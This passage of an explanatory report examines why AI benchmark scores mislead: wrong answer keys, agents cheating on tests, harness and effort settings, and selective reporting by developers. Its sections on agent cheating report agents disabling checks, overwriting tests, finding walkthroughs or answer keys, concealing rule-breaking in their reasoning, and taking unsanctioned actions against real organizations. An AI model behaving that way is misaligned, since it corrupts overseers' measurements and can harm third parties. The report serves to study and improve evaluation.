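The method may miss a wrong key if every model fails the question, because there is no pattern of success to compare with other questions. It also needs many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organizations. It therefore works better on established tests than on new ones that nearly all models fail.

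### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Very hard tests are especially prone to errors because their makers keep only the questions that current models fail. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have wrong keys. If the models can answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. But nearly all 50 wrongly keyed questions remain too, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. This raises the error rate from 5% to about 21%.

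Humanity's Last Exam used such a filter, and about 19% of the attempted questions got through it. Human reviewers then had to catch the errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that FutureHouse used one of its own AI agents and independent experts to compare 321 answers with published research. The research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half. For the remaining 20% or so, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question. The exam's organizers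 later reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. They put the rate of disagreement at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the worked solution, and several frontier models made eight attempts at it. A team at Alibaba then made the final decisions, accepting 668 questions unchanged and repairing 1,143. The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the knowledge or evidence to settle them.

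The share of the exam with a faulty question or answer is lower than 73%, because many of the repaired questions had a mistake only in the worked solution, which graders don't use. The models' scores give an estimate of how many repairs mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer, and 9.95 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If the entire gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of that exam. The same calculation for four other models also gives 26%, which is close to the estimates for chemistry and biology alone.

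Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the repaired questions correctly, but only about 24% of the rest. The filter would produce such a gap, because an easy question with a wrong key gets through as readily as a hard one. Another possible explanation is that the new key contains errors that several models share, since models helped to identify the faulty questions and suggested repairs. Experts made the final choice, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, which took part in the comparison.

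Some corrections are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because the two models do their arithmetic slightly differently on a graphics chip, which can change the results a little. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1. That is correct in theory, but the original answer may better describe what happens on real hardware.

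Wrong keys also distort the exam's reported calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, so some of the overconfidence originally recorded came from errors in the exam.

### Why errors matter more as scores rise

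A few wrong keys barely affect a weak model's score, since it would have missed most of those questions anyway. Let a be a model's true accuracy and e the share of items on which a right answer loses the mark. If these items are as difficult as the rest and wrong answers never gain a mark, the model's score is (1 − e)a. The share of its lost marks that are the test's fault is then

ea / (1 − (1 − e)a)

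If 5% of a test's items are faulty, they account for only about 1% of the marks lost by a model with a true accuracy of 20%. They account for 31% at 90% accuracy and 83% at 99%. At that level, someone who studies the best model's failures to learn what it can't yet do would mostly be looking at mistakes in the test.

Correcting a benchmark's errors can also change the order of the leading models, because only a few marks separate them. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last in one comparison on GSM8K. After corrections to the questions and the answer key, it ranked second.

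A leaked key makes this worse. On a test of 100 questions, five of them with wrong keys, a model that answers 99% of questions correctly would score about 94. A model that answers 97% of the sound questions correctly but has memorized the five wrong answers would score about 97. The less accurate model would win only because it gets credit for wrong answers.

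## Agents that score without doing the task

A model that takes a multiple-choice test can only return a letter. An agent can also search the web, run code and change files on the computer where the test is running, and it can use these abilities to cheat.

In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman reported on a search for cheating in old test records from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wants a task to measure and how the task works, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". CAISI's *Background* explains that a score obtained through a loophole is a bad measurement, regardless of what the model intended or whether a rule prohibited the loophole. It is also unfair to models that keep to the spirit of the task and score lower as a result.

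CAISI divides cheating into solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough or a newer version of the code it has to repair. This happens during the test, so it can affect even a benchmark that came out after the model's training ended. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. In one SWE-bench Verified task that CAISI reviewed, a bug was making a built-in check fail, and o4-mini switched off the check instead of fixing the bug. An honest but incomplete repair can also pass lax tests, but then only the tests are at fault.

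Agents succeeded by cheating in about 0.3% of CAISI's runs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% of those on its internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software vulnerabilities. On CVE-Bench, agents sometimes produced the effect the grader checked for without using the intended vulnerability. These rates are lower bounds, since the search for cheating may have missed cases.

### Three audits of one benchmark

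Cybench has 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. In each one, the agent has to find a hidden string, called a flag, by breaking into a practice system or analysing files. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the answer.

Three audits of Cybench found very different rates of cheating. CAISI found cheating in 0.3% of runs. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found it in 37.1% of successful runs.

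| Audit | What counts as a case | Cases | Share of all runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Success due to an answer found online | 4 | 0.3% | – |
| April 2026 | Success by finding a walkthrough or overwriting tests | 16 | – | 3.4% |
| July 2026 | Success with any sign of cheating | 78 | 15.4% | 37.1% |

The rates differ partly because CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, while the other two audits divided by successful runs only. The 78 cases from July 2026 make up 37.1% of the 210 successful runs but 15.4% of all 506 runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

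The models also differed. CAISI used records it had collected for other purposes, with uneven numbers of runs from at least 11 models, many of them from 2024 and early 2025. Of these, only o3 and GPT-5 had succeeded by finding answers online. Kouremetis and colleagues tested 22 models, most newer, on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges.

Internet access probably mattered a lot. CAISI's agents went online through general tools for running commands and code, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues gave every agent dedicated search tools. In the runs behind the 37.1% figure, they also gave the agents no instructions about cheating. Agents cheated or tried to in 167 of those runs, and 161 of those 167 involved the web.

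The audits also required different amounts of proof. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if the query named the challenge or the competition, even if it found nothing useful. Their 78 cases may therefore include runs in which the agent looked for a walkthrough, failed to find one and then solved the challenge honestly. CAISI counted only successes that resulted from cheating, and people checked each one.

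Since all of these things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. CAISI's 0.3% is too old and too conservative to show that cheating is rare among current agents. The 37.1% comes from an evaluation that combined old puzzles, published solutions and a search engine without setting any rules, so it shouldn't be applied to benchmarks in general.

### How much of the score was false

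When given no instructions about cheating, the 22 models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% with no sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten of 23, only two of them without cheating, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. But cheating on a challenge is not evidence that the model was unable to solve it, because the model may never have seriously tried.

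The same study repeated the test with two versions of the instructions. The standard version told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test's files. The severe version warned that the evaluation was monitored, listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
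| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Honest solutions | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

With the standard instruction, GPT-5.4 solved nine challenges honestly instead of two, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 instead of eight. Both models could evidently solve many of the challenges they had cheated on. If the honest solution rates under the two instructions are a fair estimate of what the models can do, cheating raised the average score by 6 or 7 points rather than 15.

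That estimate is rough because each model attempted each challenge only once under each instruction, and its total could change by about four challenges by chance. The challenges date from 2022 to 2024, so models may also have remembered some solutions from their training data. An audit of their actions would not detect this.

Eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating under the severe instruction. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents looked for answers in the test environment rose from 15 to 20.

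Other research confirms that the wording matters, though much more for some models than for others. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. Averaged over ten kinds of task, Grok 4.7 had the highest cheating score, 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, 11.2%. Adding "Don't cheat!" lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%.

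A model's cheating rate can depend just as much on the agent software it runs in. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated at an average rate of 41.6% in its developer's own software and 96.6% in general-purpose software. The comparison left out one of the ten kinds of task.

CheatBench's rates are a poor guide to how many points on an ordinary benchmark come from cheating. In most of its tasks, opening a forbidden file counts as cheating even if the agent doesn't use it. In several tasks, honest work cannot pass because the checker accepts only the planted answer. CheatBench is therefore useful for comparing how agents behave when they get stuck, but other benchmarks give agents fewer temptations to cheat.

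Even when evaluators detect every cheated run, they still have to decide whether to count those runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. For the Cybench runs without an instruction, these choices give average scores of 26.1%, 41.5% and 38.9%, respectively. Leaving runs out may inflate the scores if models cheat more often on challenges that are hard for them.

The choice had a far larger effect when METR (2026), an independent evaluation organization, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

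GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR's usual rule of counting cheated runs as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Counting the cheated runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

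### Cheating when the task has rules

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on security tasks that have a defined scope and a set of rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside that scope or breaking a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. An automated monitor searched the records of the runs for attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded.

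All five models that AISI tested, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat. GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The same model had attempted to cheat on 30.4% of the Cybench challenges under the standard instruction and 8.7% under the severe one. AISI's figure falls between these rates, so it is plausible, although the tasks and detection methods differed. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

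Asking the models about their behaviour was an unreliable check because they did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Phan and colleagues describe a similar case in CheatBench, in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs and then opened the file in its next step.

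AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected the published results. The review takes time, and AISI warns that pressure to keep up with new models could make it harder to do properly.

### When a model recognizes the benchmark

An agent that identifies the benchmark it is taking can look for the answers. The clearest case involves BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require hard-to-find information from the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model suspected two of the questions came from a test because they were oddly specific. It then identified BrowseComp and obtained the answer key. It tried the same approach in 16 other cases and failed.

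Anthropic had not restricted the model's searches and does not classify its use of the answer key as a security problem. It is still cheating by CAISI's definition, because BrowseComp is meant to measure how well a model finds information, and a model with the answer key doesn't need to find it.

Correcting for unintended solutions barely changed the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records 11 such solutions, including finding leaked answers, in a set-up where several agents worked together. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as a single agent, fell from 74.72% to 74.01% when Anthropic marked nine such solutions wrong. These corrections cover only cases that an earlier check had missed, so cheating would have had a larger effect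 on an unchecked score.

Scale AI measured a related problem on other question-answering benchmarks. Agents with web search found the published answers to about 3% of the questions, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. According to CAISI, blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. That drop presumably applies only to the affected questions, because losing the answers to 3% of a test should lower the overall score by at most about 3 points. If so, the overall score fell by roughly half a point.

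Models can often tell that they are being tested without knowing which test it is. In a study described by The Decoder, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 at distinguishing tests of agents from real tasks. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said during an evaluation that it suspected it was being tested.

In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they expressed a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This does not show that suspicion causes cheating. An agent that explores its surroundings thoroughly is more likely to find the planted opportunity, which gives it both a reason to be suspicious and a chance to cheat.

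### Careless tests or more capable agents

Careless test design may be the main cause of cheating. The AI developer Poolside found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used let agents reach reference solutions through leftover project history or web search. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside found no significant cheating in its own models' runs after it removed the leftover history. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks were badly built.

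Agents also cheat more when a task is unclear or impossible. In one chess test with a hidden opportunity to use a chess engine, the task in the original prompt was to beat the best chess programs, which agents could not do by their own play. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the task was to demonstrate chess ability with other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the changes are too large to be due to chance alone.

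Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI concludes that cheating depends a good deal on the details of training. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever satisfies the grader, so a model trained on tasks with loopholes can learn to exploit them. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that machine-learning systems have long found unexpected shortcuts of this kind.

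Other findings do suggest that cheating increases with capability. CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made coding tasks impossible to pass honestly. More capable models generally cheated more. In CheatBench, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat than current agents, and took fewer of those they found. Even so, GPT-5 cheated in at least 90% of its runs on four kinds of task.

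Some of this disagreement disappears when attempts and successes are counted separately:

share of runs passed by cheating = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that pass

On Cybench without an instruction, models attempted to cheat in 33.0% of runs, and 46.7% of those attempts ended in a pass, so 15.4% of all runs included an attempt to cheat and ended in a pass. The five models that solved the most challenges honestly under the severe instruction had attempted to cheat in 39% of their runs without one, compared with 31% for the other 17 models. But 69% of these stronger models' attempts ended in a pass, compared with 39% of the others'. Capability thus made much more difference to whether an attempt ended in a pass than to how often models tried. The stronger models would have solved some of those challenges anyway, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much better they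 are at cheating.

All the models in CAISI's Cybench data tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the challenge, but none guessed correctly. Only two models, both among the more capable, managed to cheat by finding answers online. CAISI's *Conclusion* (2025) warns that cheating may become a larger threat if better models also get better at finding new ways to do it.

Designing better tests may also become harder. Poolside reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the leaked project history was the shallowest of several problems, and that changing the benchmarks alone could not fix the deepest ones. The clean result in Poolside's technical report is consistent with this, since the judge behind it looked only for specific kinds of cheating.

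More capable agents can also do more damage when they go beyond the task. AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. But according to Scientific American, agents exceeded their instructions even in some runs where they could have completed the task as intended. In an incident the same month involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems, partly because of reward gaming.

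Careless design creates many of the opportunities to cheat, and an agent's capability affects how many it can use. Training can apparently make an agent less willing to use them, since Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in CheatBench, had the lowest overall cheating score. Its cheating rate still ranged from zero on software engineering to 62% on mathematical research, so a low rate on one kind of task is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

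## How developers run, choose and report their scores

Even when a model does all the work itself, two careful evaluations can produce very different scores. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that makes the benchmark, confirms that figure but also reports a score of 62.7% for the same model in a different harness.

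### What the harness lets a model remember

ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI then turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning between moves and one that summarizes a long record instead of cutting it, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

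ARC Prize tested Astra on a less public set of games at six levels of reasoning effort. The provider's harness in this table uses the same two settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the provider's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. In the standard harness, it scored lower at low effort than at none, and the reason is unclear. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

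OpenAI has good reasons for its choice. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and people who use them in ChatGPT or its coding product, Codex, get both settings, so a test without them is a poor guide to how the models perform in use. ARC Prize wants every model to face the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons between companies easier, and it believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games through that interface. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

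Mixing the two kinds of result is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. In a note, OpenAI discloses that Astra used OpenAI's harness, but not that the other models didn't. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness. That is a vendor's figure from a different set-up, but it suggests that 30.2% greatly understates what Opus 5 can do with similar help.

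### Prompts, effort and repeated attempts

Changes to the prompt are less visible. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to follow each project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. According to OpenAI, the message resembles one in Codex, and nobody optimized it for the test. With the message, Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 53.5%. OpenAI did not publish a score without it, so the message's effect is unknown.

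A model's reasoning effort setting can change its score by more than the usual gap between competing models. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 43 points at low effort and 57 at maximum on an index that combines several benchmarks. The maximum setting takes longer and costs more on many tasks, so someone who uses the model at a lower setting may get much weaker results than the headline score suggests.

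An evaluator also has to decide how to score repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and its attempts are independent. Its expected score is 60% with one attempt, 68% if the evaluator takes the majority answer from five attempts, and 99% if one correct answer in five is enough. Majority voting helps only on questions that the model usually gets right. If the chance per attempt is 40%, voting over five attempts lowers the expected score to 32%.

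A model's attempts at a task are rarely independent, because it tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Astra's score rose from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% within four. OpenAI reported both figures and used the single-attempt score in its table. The four-attempt score is still useful to someone who can easily check each result and try again.

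### Memory, time and missing tasks

The memory and processing power available to an agent can also affect its score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than when Anthropic strictly enforced the benchmark's recommended amounts.

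Under strict enforcement, the system stopped a task as soon as it went over its resource limit, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced this to 2.1% but did not clearly change the score, because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Removing the limits raised the score by almost 4 more points, because the agent could install large software packages or run demanding tests.

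The limits can therefore favour one model over another. In a statistics task, some models install standard data-analysis packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, allowing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

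Limits on the length of a task can matter even more. In OpenAI's recent version of ExploitBench, agents try to exploit 20 browser vulnerabilities from the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% in a similar set-up where it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, which is about seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times its higher one.

Some scores do not cover the whole benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 tasks could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

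Refusals create a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable models decline some biology and security tasks, and evaluators can pass these to an older Claude model. When Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) counted the tasks passed to older models as failures, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 85.02% to 79.03%. The older models had handled 23 of 267 tasks and, judging by the percentages, solved 16 of them. The higher score includes their answers, as the service a customer gets does, while the lower one counts only what Fable 5.1 did by itself. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers of the previous version could not easily tell which model had answered.

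### A two-point lead at launch

In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. To judge this 2.1-point lead, a reader would need to know how many tasks and attempts each score is based on, who ran Fable 5.1 and in which harness, what limits applied, and how the evaluators counted refusals. The table's notes include none of this information for Terminal-Bench. According to the notes, every score is the highest at any effort level.

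On earlier versions of the benchmark, memory limits changed one Claude model's score by up to 6 points, and the treatment of refusals changed Fable 5.1's by about as much. Either could reverse a 2-point lead. Differences in how the models were tested are much less likely to account for Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3%. Reasoning effort is unlikely to explain it, because each score is that model's highest at any effort level. Of the other measured effects described so far, only a change of harness has moved a score by as much as 20 points.

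The table also changed after OpenAI published it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. The table first listed Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 as 87.8%, then as 78% and then as 83%, and has since returned to 87.8%. The private part of this test has 41 problems, so these percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, or 40 problems.

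Those few problems determine how convincing Astra's lead is. Suppose Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did. With scores of 40 and 36, the models would then differ on four problems, and if they were equally good, one of them would win all four about one time in eight. With scores of 40 and 32, they would differ on eight, and one of them would win all eight less than once in 100 times. Astra's lead therefore looked much more reliable in the second version of the table than in the first.

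OpenAI told Forlini that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the available models' performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few points. Some of the changes helped Anthropic, whose two models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a healthcare benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said settings often change in the last days before a launch and such updates were unsurprising. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They said companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get a better number, and that OpenAI's technical report did not even give the number of items in its hallucination test. Astra's error rate on that test had changed from 4.2% to 2% and back.

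### What choosing the best result adds

The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning effort. The published score of 99.9% matches the result at high effort. The average across the five effort levels that use reasoning was 98.7%, so reporting the best result added about 1.2 points. That makes little difference for scores so close to 100%, but the same practice can add more when results vary more.

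Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the published score will on average be too high by

expected gain = d × σ

where d depends only on N. For σ, the table uses a value from agent benchmarks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of individual tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found standard deviations of more than 1.5 points between repeated runs of the whole benchmark, even with the randomness setting, temperature, at zero.

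| Equal variants tested | d | Expected gain if σ is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 points |

Running one model N times and publishing the best run produces the same gain. The reader sees an ordinary score and error bar, with no sign of the other runs.

In practice, the variants usually differ in quality, and choosing the best one is a normal part of development. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true abilities. The winner's score then exceeds the average by d√(σ² + τ²), but part of that is real. The part due to luck is

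inflation = dσ² / √(σ² + τ²)

If a developer tests ten variants, and the standard deviations of their true scores and of the measurement noise are both 10 points, the winner will score about 22 points above the average. Around 11 of those points reflect a better model, and the other 11 would disappear in a new test.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting became a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that some developers tested many unreleased variants under anonymous names, saw the ratings privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested ten between January and March, and academic laboratories tested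 none.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. As an experiment, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose between the two ratings benefits from the noise. Each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equal models would gain about 22 points by luck.

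LMArena itself estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points. The two figures are compatible, because a rating with more votes has a smaller standard error. LMArena also rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points, and it has the better argument, because the 100-point figure comes from a simulation whose result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Singh and colleagues also give inconsistent results, with about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. A gain of 10 to 20 points from luck alone is more plausible. That is still enough to change the order at the top, where the best models from four companies were within 22 points of each other in March 2026.

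LMArena says the bias disappears as people vote after a model's release. The earlier selection doesn't affect these new votes, but they take time to outweigh the old ones. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and a score that luck has raised by 11 points, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess to about 7 points, unless the site discards the earlier votes. LMArena also says it is good to help developers find their best model. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, replies that keeping scores unpublished rewards developers for submitting many variants and hides how well their other models did.

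Developers with more models on the site also received more of its users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In an experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can help a model on similar prompts, but it didn't measure how far a model would rise on Arena itself.

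The rules now do more to guard against lucky scores, but they are no stricter about secrecy. LMArena (2025) introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten variants at once. The label stayed until 2,000 people had voted after the model's release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends the label to any model that collected votes anonymously before its release, regardless of the number of variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps this broader rule.

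Singh and colleagues asked Arena to set a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena has done neither, and still lets developers test as many variants as the system can handle and shares those results only with them. In its 2025 policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in the 2026 versions it promises only a portion of the data.

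### The Llama 4 that people could not download

When Meta launched Llama 4, it announced a rating of 1417 on Arena for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. This was not the version that people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

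heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customized versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Meta said that it was trying out many versions, and it denied having artificially raised its scores. In 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview reported by The Decoder that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving after disagreements with the company, but the admission fits what Arena had already found.

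Collecting more votes would not have solved this problem. People may really have preferred the experimental version's answers, so its rating could have been accurate for a model that nobody could download. Arena's 2026 rules address this by requiring a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

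### Access to FrontierMath

OpenAI's ties to the FrontierMath benchmark raised doubts about one of its most impressive results. Epoch AI presented the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI announced on 20 December that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the funding at about the same time. It explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could see most of the solutions only after the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025.

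Under its contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the funder. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 launch. However, the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying. In the discussion below the January post, Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI also began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

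The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched this one. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems. The released model also used less computation than the one in the December demonstration. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's.

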